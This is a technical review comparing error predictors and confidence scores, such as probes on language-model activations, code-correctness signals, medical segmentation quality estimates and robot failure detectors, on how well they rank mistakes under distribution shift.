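Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared methods of scoring confidence on 17 language datasets. None of the methods consistently beat the maximum softmax probability by a clear margin across familiar, shifted and deliberately difficult data, even though they used extra labelled data or computation. Results also varied by task. Monte Carlo dropout did best on detecting duplicates but poorly on judging whether one sentence follows from another,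 especially on shifted data.

In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two scores that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability that a language model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct, and it requires no training. P(IK), for "I know", comes from a trained predictor that sees only the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues tested older proprietary models and released no code, which made the work hard to repeat.

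Orgad and colleagues later trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, some for the same task and some for different tasks. According to Stacey and colleagues, these probes rarely beat scores that need no training on errors. Orgad is also an author of the ProbeDrift study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### ProbeDrift's datasets

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes for ProbeDrift, which keeps the test questions fixed and changes only the probe's training data. They tested the probes on six datasets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) have short answers, averaging 2 words. PubmedQA (medical research) and the news summarization datasets XSum and CNN/DailyMail have long ones, averaging 37 words. The main experiments used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

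Each probe had 1,800 training examples, drawn from one of five increasingly distant sources. Here are the sources for two of the test sets:

| Setting | Training data for the SciQ test | Training data for the XSum test |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | SciQ | XSum |
| Mixed | nine other datasets from both tasks | nine other datasets from both tasks |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | SamSum (summaries of chats) |
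| Several datasets, other task | SamSum, XSum, CNN/DailyMail | six question-answering datasets |
| One dataset, other task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

### Results on short answers

The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over the three short-answer datasets. The middle-layer probe is SAPLMA applied to a layer halfway through the language model. The attention probe uses information about which earlier words the model draws on as it generates text. The hybrid combines the sequence probability with a measure of how far an answer's hidden states lie from the training examples.

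| Model | Score | Same dataset | Mixed | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama | Attention probe | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama | Hybrid | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama | Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma | Middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
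| Gemma | Attention probe | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | Hybrid | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Gemma | Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On Llama, the middle-layer probe beats the sequence probability when it is trained on questions from the test dataset (0.63 against 0.57). When trained on any other data, it still ranks errors better than chance but worse than the sequence probability, which takes no extra computation. On Gemma, the probe does worse than the sequence probability even when trained on questions from the test dataset, so a team using Gemma would have no reason to train it.

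The other learned predictors did no better. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 probes and hybrids on both models in the four shifted settings, giving 88 results for short answers. Only one of these, from the hybrid on Llama with mixed training data, beat the sequence probability. Its lead was 0.02, and it falls behind when answers are marked by exact match or ROUGE-L. The attention probe may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed to check individual claims rather than whole answers.

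The results don't get steadily worse from left to right. On Llama, the middle-layer probe does worse after training on one question-answering dataset (0.26) than on three summarisation datasets (0.35). This gap comes largely from CoQA, where the probe scores 0.03 after training on medical questions and 0.33 after training on summaries. On TriviaQA, it does better after training on medical questions (0.46) than on summaries (0.36). Two datasets evidently aren't similar just because they share a task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including the variety of the training data and the length of the answers.

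Small gaps in the table mean little because each probe was trained only once. Stacey and colleagues repeated training five times for the middle-layer probe on Llama, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. The average was 0.31 in the mixed setting, compared with 0.36 in the original run, and 0.22 for several datasets from the other task, compared with 0.30. The main table may therefore slightly overstate how well the middle-layer probe works on shifted data.

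### Results on long answers

On long answers the sequence probability is no better than chance. Its prediction-rejection ratio is −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. One likely reason is that a sequence probability shrinks with every extra word, so it ranks long answers partly by length. The middle-layer probe is much better than this on familiar data but not on shifted data:

| Model | Same dataset | Mixed | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
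|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The probe beats the sequence probability in every column, but the sequence probability does no better than guessing. Stacey and colleagues also tried several other scores that need no labelled errors. The best of these on Llama, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree, reached 0.10. With AlignScore as the grader, nothing they tested is much use for finding errors in long answers from unfamiliar datasets.

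### How the marking method changes the results

For the next table, Stacey and colleagues tested middle-layer probes trained on AlignScore's marks for Llama's answers, changing only the method used to mark the test answers.

| Answers | Test marks from | Same dataset | Mixed | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
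| Short | Exact match | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Short | GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long | AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Long | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

For short answers, the probe keeps more of its performance when GPT-5 does the marking, but it still gets worse in every shifted setting. Under exact match, the sequence probability reaches 0.69, so the probe trails it by more on shifted data than under AlignScore. Unfortunately, there is no comparison with the sequence probability under GPT-5's marks, where the probe looks best.

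The results for long answers depend much more on the marking. Stacey and colleagues also trained probes on GPT-5's marks and tested them on PubmedQA:

| Training marks | Test marks | Same dataset | Mixed | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

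A probe trained on PubmedQA with GPT-5's marks ranks the test answers well when scored against GPT-5's marks (0.69), but slightly worse than chance when scored against AlignScore's (−0.08). The probe and the answers are the same in both cases, so the two sets of marks must differ on which answers are good. For example, some of Llama's answers are a bare "yes" or "no", and these get low marks from AlignScore.

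The probe trained on GPT-5's grades for summaries still reaches 0.46 on PubmedQA. ProbeDrift's finding that probes fail on unfamiliar long answers is therefore less certain than its finding on short ones. Testers working with long answers should have people grade a few hundred of them before choosing an automatic grading method, and use the same method for training and testing.

### What earlier evaluations left out

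Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 16 papers on probes published since 2024. Three had no tests on shifted data. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of shifted datasets, which helps explain why their conclusions differ. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% of papers tested only one type of shift, but their table lists six of the 13, or 46%.

Seven of the 13 papers reported that their method beat every baseline on shifted data. Four of the seven had no strong baseline based on the language model's own probabilities, and the other three had no simple middle-layer probe as a baseline. The only paper with both baselines did not claim that its method beat them. Each of the seven claims therefore lacks a comparison that matters in ProbeDrift, though this doesn't prove any of them wrong.

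### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They compared the probes with two baselines. The first, the *assessor*, predicts success from the question's text alone, using numerical summaries from a separate OpenAI model. The second is the confidence the language model states when asked. Each cell below gives the probe's error AUROC, followed by that of the better baseline.

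| Test dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.826 / 0.759 |
| Notable people | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.708 / 0.594 |
| Cities | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.842 / 0.758 | 0.880 / 0.694 |
| Medals | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.586 / 0.622 | 0.770 / 0.665 |
| Arithmetic | 0.858 / 0.623 | 0.837 / 0.517 | 0.835 / 0.913 |
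| GSM8K | 0.534 / 0.558 | 0.601 / 0.584 | 0.499 / 0.598 |

On familiar trivia, the assessor beats the probe for five of the six language models in the study. On the other datasets it usually falls well behind. Excluding GSM8K, the probe wins 22 of the 24 comparisons on shifted data. The paper describes the probe as the strongest method everywhere except GSM8K, but its table shows two other exceptions, Qwen on medals and the larger Llama on arithmetic. The assessor seems to learn which kinds of trivia question are hard, while the activations contain more general information about what the model knows.

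The probe may be detecting something fairly narrow, such as how familiar a name is to the model. Among the people whose birth years one model got right, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe that measured familiarity would do well on questions about people and cities but would be little help with a word problem about selling clips to friends. Some models also replied "I don't know" to certain questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as errors, and the probe gave them very low scores. Anyone can find such errors by reading the replies, so including them probably makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

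On GSM8K, the probe trained on trivia questions performs close to chance. More training data didn't help, and on the other datasets 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the results of the full 48,540. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the activations contain usable information that the trivia probe misses. The language models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, and the researchers gave the one reasoning model in the study no special prompt to reason, so the result may not apply to models that work through a problem before answering.

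### A separate language model as the predictor

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a whole language model, Qwen3-8B, as an error predictor. It takes a question, an answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. They train it on eight language models' answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, then test it on two models whose answers were not in the training data, and on TriviaQA. They compare this general predictor with P(True) and with a specific predictor trained on answers from the model or dataset being tested.

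| Test | Predictor | Error AUROC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, Phi-3-mini | General | 0.876 | 80.0% | 0.017 |
| | Specific | 0.853 | 78.7% | 0.026 |
| | P(True) | 0.643 | 68.2% | 0.042 |
| New model, Qwen3-32B | General | 0.877 | 87.1% | 0.029 |
| | Specific | 0.876 | 87.3% | 0.022 |
| | P(True) | 0.861 | 87.0% | 0.074 |
| New dataset, TriviaQA | General | 0.896 | 82.8% | 0.105 |
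| | Specific | 0.895 | 84.4% | 0.023 |
| | P(True) | 0.839 | 82.7% | 0.155 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the general predictor transfers better between models than between datasets. This is true of its calibration and its accuracy, which is the share of answers it correctly identifies as right or wrong. But in this one test on TriviaQA, it ranked answers just as well as the predictor trained there, though it had roughly 80,000 training examples against 10,000. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA examples raised its accuracy to 84.4% and cut its calibration error to 0.031, while its error AUROC stayed at 0.896.

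A language-model predictor probably transfers well because it can use facts it has already learned. If it has learned the capital of Australia, it can detect a wrong answer in a trivia quiz as easily as in an exam. In a related experiment, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors better than Llama3-70B did (0.875 against 0.788), but the two were almost level when they were given only the questions (0.753 against 0.747). The stronger model's advantage therefore seems to come from checking the answers. We should expect such a predictor to be weaker on subjects it has learned little about.

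### Whether the findings conflict

ProbeDrift seems to contradict the two more favourable studies, but the three used different baselines and different shifts.

| Study | Main shifts | Baseline | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | to other question sets and between tasks | sequence probability | probe loses on short answers |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | trivia to other facts, then to mathematics | question text, stated confidence | probe usually wins on facts and arithmetic, but not on GSM8K |
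| Xiao and colleagues | exam questions to trivia | P(True) | general predictor wins |

ProbeDrift's middle-layer probe also ranks unfamiliar short answers better than chance, so the studies agree on that point. They would conflict only if the question-only probes also beat the sequence probability, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test. The sequence probability was a strong score for short factual answers in ProbeDrift, so it might well have beaten the question-only probes on cities and birth years too. Adding this comparison would take little compute, because the language models have already written the answers.

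The question-only probes also faced an easier shift. A question about which country a city is in resembles a trivia question, and both have short factual answers. The shift to GSM8K is larger, and the probes fail there, as the results in ProbeDrift would suggest. The amount of training data explains little of the difference, since Stacey and colleagues found that quadrupling it raised their middle-layer probe's ratio only from 0.36 to 0.40 in the mixed setting.

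The right baseline depends on when someone needs the score. A company might want to send hard questions to a more expensive model before the cheaper one starts writing. No sequence probability exists at that point, so the relevant comparison is with the assessor, and a question-only probe looks useful for factual questions. If the company wants to filter finished short answers, it should start with the sequence probability.

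Xiao and colleagues' result is hardest to compare with the others because their predictor is a different kind of system. It requires a full pass through an 8-billion-parameter model for each answer, whereas a probe reuses activations that the language model computes anyway.

### Code in a new language or from a new benchmark

Code can be labeled more objectively because a program either passes its tests or fails them, although tests can miss errors. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model was then shown its own programs and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each one was correct. This gives two things to predict: whether the *program* passes its tests, and whether the model's *verdict* on it is right. The two can differ, since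 the verdict is right when the model answers "No" for a faulty program.

The first shift changes the programming language between Python, C++ and Java but keeps the same problems. The second changes the benchmark between LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The simple score is the probability of "Yes" for programs and the probability of the chosen answer for verdicts. The probe uses the full hidden state just before the model answers, and the value probe uses a small part of it. All figures are error AUROC, averaged over three splits of the problems.

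| Target and model | Score | Same language | New language | Puzzles to practical tasks | Practical tasks to puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen | Simple | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| | Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.815 |
| Program, gpt-oss | Simple | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.721 |
| | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.575 | 0.690 |
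| | Value probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.712 |
| Verdict, Qwen | Simple | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| | Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | Simple | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| | Probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

Each language is the test language equally often in the "same" and "new" columns, so the simple score barely changes between them. A fall in a probe's result therefore comes from the change in its training data, as in ProbeDrift. For programs, the ordinary probe loses most of its lead over the simple score on Qwen and nearly all of it on gpt-oss. For gpt-oss's verdicts, the probe loses 0.106 but stays far ahead of the simple score, which is close to chance.

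Changing the benchmark does more damage. The ordinary probe then ranks verdicts at about chance in both directions. Campos and colleagues write that predictors of program correctness transfer between benchmarks, and those predictors do rank programs better than chance. But after the change, no trained predictor in the study beats the simple score by more than 0.006, and the researchers disregard differences below 0.02 between individual results. A team with a new kind of programming task should use the simple score, which needs no labelled programs.

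The value probe adapts an idea that Huang and colleagues tested on ordinary text. Campos and colleagues copy a small part of the hidden state from one program's run into another's, and learn which part makes the second verdict switch to match the first. The value probe reads only that part, which has six dimensions. When the language changed, it predicted Qwen's verdicts better than the best ordinary method by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of ±0.021. Random six-dimensional parts did much worse, so reading fewer numbers doesn't by itself explain the benefit. The value probe had no such advantage on gpt-oss.

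All these figures pool programs written for different problems, which causes the same difficulty as pooling severities of fog. A predictor can score well by recognising hard problems, even if it can't tell a good program from a bad one for the same problem. On Qwen, a probe using the hidden state from before the model wrote any code scored 0.891 on familiar languages, slightly better than the 0.886 for a probe given the finished program. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These predictors can help a team decide which problems need testing, but they are little help in choosing the best of ten programs for the same problem.

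Letting the model reason before it judges may be a better use of effort. On a sample of 498 programs, gpt-oss's "Yes" probability had an error AUROC of 0.68 when it answered at once and 0.73 when it reasoned first. Campos and colleagues note that their trained predictors score higher than 0.73, but they do so only on familiar languages and reached 0.67 to 0.71 on new ones. The samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Reasoning also took about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

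### Which models these studies cover

All four recent studies used models with published weights. Stacey and colleagues' main results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Campos and colleagues used models with 20 and 30 billion, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used models with 7 to 70 billion, and Xiao and colleagues used models with 3 to 72 billion. None tested error predictors on a leading proprietary model, and GPT-5 appears in ProbeDrift only as a grader. Campos and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for Google's Gemini models, both as an example of probes already in use as monitors and to support the point that probes are weak on shifted data.

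The results don't show a clear trend with model size. The question-only probe for Llama 3.3 70B transferred between more pairs of datasets than the probes for smaller models, but it was the only model of that size in the study, and its result on GSM8K was the worst of the six. Larger models aren't always better at judging their own answers either. When Xiao and colleagues tested models without training them for the task, Llama3.1-8B reached an error AUROC of 0.717 on its own answers, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B.

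More accurate models also make fewer errors for a predictor to learn from. GPT-5 marked only 7% of the SciQ answers in ProbeDrift as wrong, so 1,800 training examples at that rate would include about 126 errors. A stronger model would need more questions, or harder ones, to produce as many errors.

Outside researchers can't train a probe on a model whose developer keeps its activations private. Xiao and colleagues' predictor uses only the question, the answer and the model's name, so anyone with access to a leading model could test whether that kind of predictor transfers.

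## Testing predictors for segmentation and robot control

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a program that outlines a tumour can get most of the outline right, and a robot can make many good movements before it drops a cup. An error predictor for these tasks has to rank outputs by how wrong they are. It also has to combine scores for thousands of pixels or hundreds of moments into a single score. For a robot, it has to give the warning while the operator still has time to step in.

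### Measuring a partly wrong outline

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The usual quality measure is the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a deer covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 72 are correct, the Dice score is 2 × 72 ÷ 180 = 0.8.

Segmentation outlines often have no natural cut-off between right and wrong, so error AUROC can't be used. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) therefore measures AURC, with 1 minus the Dice score as the risk of each image.

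AURC also reflects how much worse one outline is than another. Zenk and colleagues give the example of four scans with risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Ranking them in that order gives an AURC of 0.335. Swapping the first two raises it to 0.435, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.336. A rank correlation penalises both swaps equally, although the last two scans have nearly the same risk.

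### From many pixels to one score

The simplest way to score a whole image is to average the uncertainty of its pixels, but this tends to give small objects lower scores. Pixels along an outline are usually uncertain even when the outline is good, and a large object has more of them. Suppose a nearby deer has 400 edge pixels with an uncertainty of 0.5, in an image of 10,000 pixels where the rest have none. The average is 0.02. In another image of the same size, a distant deer has 40 such edge pixels, but the model has also missed much of its body, which adds 30 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.9. The average is 0.0047, so the failed outline gets a lower uncertainty score than the good one.

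Zenk and colleagues tested several remedies. One leaves out a band of pixels around the predicted edge, and another uses only the least confident patch of the image. Neither was best on every dataset.

Ensemble disagreement compares whole outlines instead of averaging over pixels. Zenk and colleagues train five networks from different random starting points, have each one outline the same scan, and average the Dice scores of the ten possible pairs of outlines. A low average means the networks disagree, so the outline is suspect. This method needs no examples of mistakes, but it requires training and running five networks.

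### A learned quality score against ensemble disagreement

The benchmark's main learned predictor is a *quality network*, which estimates the Dice score from a scan and its predicted outline. It trains on the segmentation network's outlines for held-out patients from the same source as that network's training data, so the mistakes it learns from are in-distribution.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over five training splits. Lower is better. All three scores rank the same ensemble's outlines, so differences in segmentation quality can't explain the gaps.

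| Dataset | Training cases | Change in the test data | Ensemble disagreement | Quality network | Average pixel uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tumours | 367 | none | 8.4 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Brain tumours | 235 | more low-grade tumours | 10.5 | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Brain tumours, single slices | 939 | artificial corruptions | 7.6 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Heart | 190 | new scanner makers | 11.8 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
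| Covid lung lesions | 160 | new institutions | 24.0 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Prostate | 26 | new institutions | 23.0 | 30.2 | 23.4 |

The quality network beats average pixel uncertainty on four of the six datasets but does worse than ensemble disagreement on all six. Average pixel uncertainty is a weak baseline. On kidney tumours, its rank correlation with the true Dice score is zero, compared with 0.65 for the quality network and 0.75 for ensemble disagreement.

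The gap between the quality network and disagreement is smallest on kidney tumours, which have no deliberate shift, and on brain tumours, where the training data already included some low-grade cases. It is largest on the two datasets with new institutions. Poor transfer by the quality network would explain this pattern, but the prostate network also had very few training cases. On the prostate data, its rank correlation with the true Dice score is only 0.44, compared with 0.79 for average pixel uncertainty.

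The quality network may also have been at a disadvantage. It was trained on outlines from single networks, which differ slightly from the ensemble's. Earlier versions of the method balanced good and bad outlines in training, but Zenk and colleagues did not.

Each figure in the table combines familiar and shifted scans, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the shift worsened either score's performance. Pooling the scans could also favour a score that merely detects scans from a new hospital. That probably doesn't explain these results, because the method that best detected shifted scans on most datasets, which measured distance between internal features, was not among the best at ranking failures.

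A team without the compute for five networks can run one network several times with dropout and compare the resulting outlines. This gave an AURC of 8.9 on kidney tumours and 24.8 on the prostate. If there is time for only one pass, the quality network is a reasonable choice when the shift is mild. With a single segmentation network, its AURC was 9.8 on kidney tumours, better than the 14.0 of the best untrained pixel score, but 31.9 on the prostate, worse than the 26.9 of the best such score.

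Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors. In one kidney scan, all the networks marked the same structure outside the kidneys, so disagreement did not reveal the mistake.

### Combining scores over time

A robot policy turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so a detector can produce a new score at every planning step. The error label usually covers a whole attempt at the task, called a *rollout*, and records whether the robot succeeded.

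A detector that adds up the scores from the start can end up measuring only elapsed time. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 at every step, a successful rollout ends after 10 steps, and a failed one runs to the limit of 20. The totals are 10 and 20, which separate the two perfectly, but the failed rollout's total passes 10 only after the successful robot would have finished.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that adding up scores could improve accuracy but made warnings come much later, mostly because failed rollouts lasted longer. Using only the latest score set off alarms in most successful rollouts. Adding the scores within a short sliding window worked better than either method.

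They also propose *timestep-wise accuracy*, a measure that rewards early warnings. A detector scores 1 − *d* on a failed rollout if it flags the failure after a fraction *d* of the maximum time, and 0 if it misses it. Timestep-wise accuracy is the average of the mean score over failed rollouts and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm at the first step gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. One that flags every failed rollout and no successful ones, but only at the very end, also gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5.

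### A detector that learns only from successes

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, is trained without examples of failure. It combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, using the error of a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful rollouts. This error is larger on unfamiliar images. The second measures how widely the policy's planned actions spread when it plans several times from the same images. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high.

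The tests cover three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). FIPER learned each simulated task from 50 successful rollouts and each real one from 10. The shifts change details such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair.

FIPER flagged 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum time, but also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. Its timestep-wise accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the best of four existing methods. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.66 on the sorting task to 0.96 on the chair task.

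These baselines are strong, but none is a classifier trained on both successes and failures, so the comparison can't show whether training without failure data hurts performance. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results across the five test environments, so the figures probably overstate every method's performance somewhat.

### A detector that learns from failures

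*SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its detector is a small network that takes a policy's internal features as input, much as a probe does with a language model's. Gu and colleagues train it on successful and failed rollouts of some tasks and test it on others, so its training mistakes are in-distribution only for the seen tasks. In training, every moment of a failed rollout counts as a failure, even those before anything went wrong.

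There are three sets of tests:

- LIBERO-10 has ten simulated household tasks with 50 rollouts each. Three tasks are unseen.
- SimplerEnv has four simulated tasks for each of two robots, with 100 rollouts per task. One task per robot is unseen.
- The real-robot test has 13 tasks for a Franka arm, each with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts. Three tasks are unseen.

On LIBERO-10, a simulated rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so a detector could identify failures perfectly just by counting time. Gu and colleagues avoid this by scoring every rollout of a task at the length of the shortest rollout for that task.

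The table gives error AUROC, here the chance that a detector rates a successful rollout as safer than a failed one. SAFE-MLP is the version of the detector that scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. STAC-Single is a simple score that measures how much the policy changes its plan from one planning step to the next. The last column uses the spread of ten sampled plans. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are policies that follow written instructions.

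| Policy and tests | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | STAC-Single, unseen | Spread of plans, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | – | 0.654 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.745 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.679 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.380 | – |

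Averaged over the four simulated settings, SAFE-MLP's result falls from 0.814 on seen tasks to 0.780 on unseen ones. The result for the spread of plans barely changes (0.713 to 0.708), as expected, because Gu and colleagues choose the unseen tasks at random. SAFE-MLP's drop therefore probably comes from its training on other tasks. It still has the best average on unseen tasks, but a score that needs no labelled failures beats it in two of the four settings.

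On the real arm, SAFE-MLP loses 61% of its advantage over chance. Gu and colleagues suggest that these tasks are more varied, so their failures have less in common. SAFE-MLP still beats every other method there, but the best simple score, based on the policy's own output probabilities, reaches only 0.535, and Gu and colleagues did not run the scores that require sampling several plans. The drop may be slightly exaggerated, because they chose the detector's settings by its results on the seen tasks.

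Gu and colleagues had people mark the moment in each failed rollout when they would have stepped in. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it caught 40% of failures after a single step. An alarm that early can't depend on much of the robot's behaviour, so SAFE-MLP may be recognising hard tasks or difficult starting positions. That would help an operator decide whether to start a task, but such early alarms are little evidence of whether SAFE-MLP can detect a robot going wrong.

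### Retests and successors in 2026

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, retested SAFE using only the first quarter of each rollout. Their own detector, ActProbe, also learns from successes and failures, but it uses the change between successive plans, the size of the planned movements, the elapsed time and a task description instead of internal features. All the trained methods used 50 rollouts per task. Each cell gives error AUROC on seen tasks, then unseen tasks.

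| Policy and tests | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.773 / 0.589 | 0.653 / 0.652 | 0.801 / 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.809 / 0.679 | – | 0.763 / 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 / 0.615 | 0.736 / 0.738 | 0.774 / 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa (single-stage tasks) | 0.737 / 0.710 | 0.623 / 0.660 | 0.700 / 0.738 |

With π0 and GR00T, SAFE-MLP beats the simple score on seen tasks but does worse than it on unseen ones. ProbeDrift found the same reversal for short answers on Llama. ActProbe's performance drops much less, and it beats STAC-Single on unseen tasks in all three settings where both apply, so learning from failures can still help. Huang and colleagues attribute SAFE's drop to internal features that mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which lets a detector memorise its training tasks.

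The retest's results also differ from the original ones. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP had hardly any gap between seen and unseen tasks in Gu and colleagues' tests, but the gap here is 0.184. This may be because early warnings are harder to give, or because the two studies held out different tasks. If the "first quarter" is a quarter of each rollout's own length, a detector could also benefit again from counting time, because failed rollouts that run to the time limit contribute more steps than successful ones.

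Two other successors address the timing and variety of failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the time of failure in training as well as evaluation, and sets joint limits on false alarms and on failures missed early. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a score that works well on jerky movements with one that works well on robots that endlessly repeat an action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks, so a detector tested on one kind of failure may miss another.

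### How few failures the tests contain

The evidence for segmentation and robot control comes from far fewer examples than for image classification, where a shifted test set can hold tens of thousands of images. Zenk and colleagues' prostate test set has 92 scans, only six of them from the familiar source. In Gu and colleagues' LIBERO-10 tests, the detector trains on 210 rollouts. π0 succeeds 85% of the time, so only about 31 of those rollouts are failures, and the three unseen tasks add about 22 failures for testing.

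The results depend heavily on which tasks are held out. Across three random choices of unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP's result for π0 on those tasks had a standard deviation of 0.12, far larger than most of the gaps between methods. Training the detector usually takes less than a minute, so once the rollouts exist, a tester could quickly repeat the test with each of the ten tasks held out in turn.

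## Finding out why the ranking failed

A low error AUROC on shifted data shows that a predictor ranks mistakes badly but not why, and different causes need different repairs. For example, a new training loss won't help if the classifier simply makes more mistakes, nor will more training data if the images lack the necessary detail. The table lists five possible causes in the order a tester should check them. Several can apply at once, so finishing the list is worthwhile even after one check gives a clear answer.

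| Possible cause | Sign | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor never learned | it also ranks fresh familiar data badly | tested on ImageNet |
| Only the error rate changed | AURC or AUGRC rises, but error AUROC stays level | follows from the definition |
| The link between features and errors changed | a predictor retrained on shifted data ranks well | tested on language-model probes |
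| Inputs look like another class | confident mistakes resemble training images of the wrong class | plausible, from visual inspection |
| The training mistakes were too few or too narrow | more mistakes, or more varied ones, improve the ranking | variety partly tested, number of mistakes untested |

### A predictor that never learned

The tester should first compute error AUROC for both the predictor and the simple score on fresh data of the familiar kind. If the predictor ranks mistakes poorly there, its poor ranking on corrupted or shifted data isn't a failure to transfer. On the wildlife camera photographs, for example, ConfidNet was already far behind the simple score before the cameras changed.

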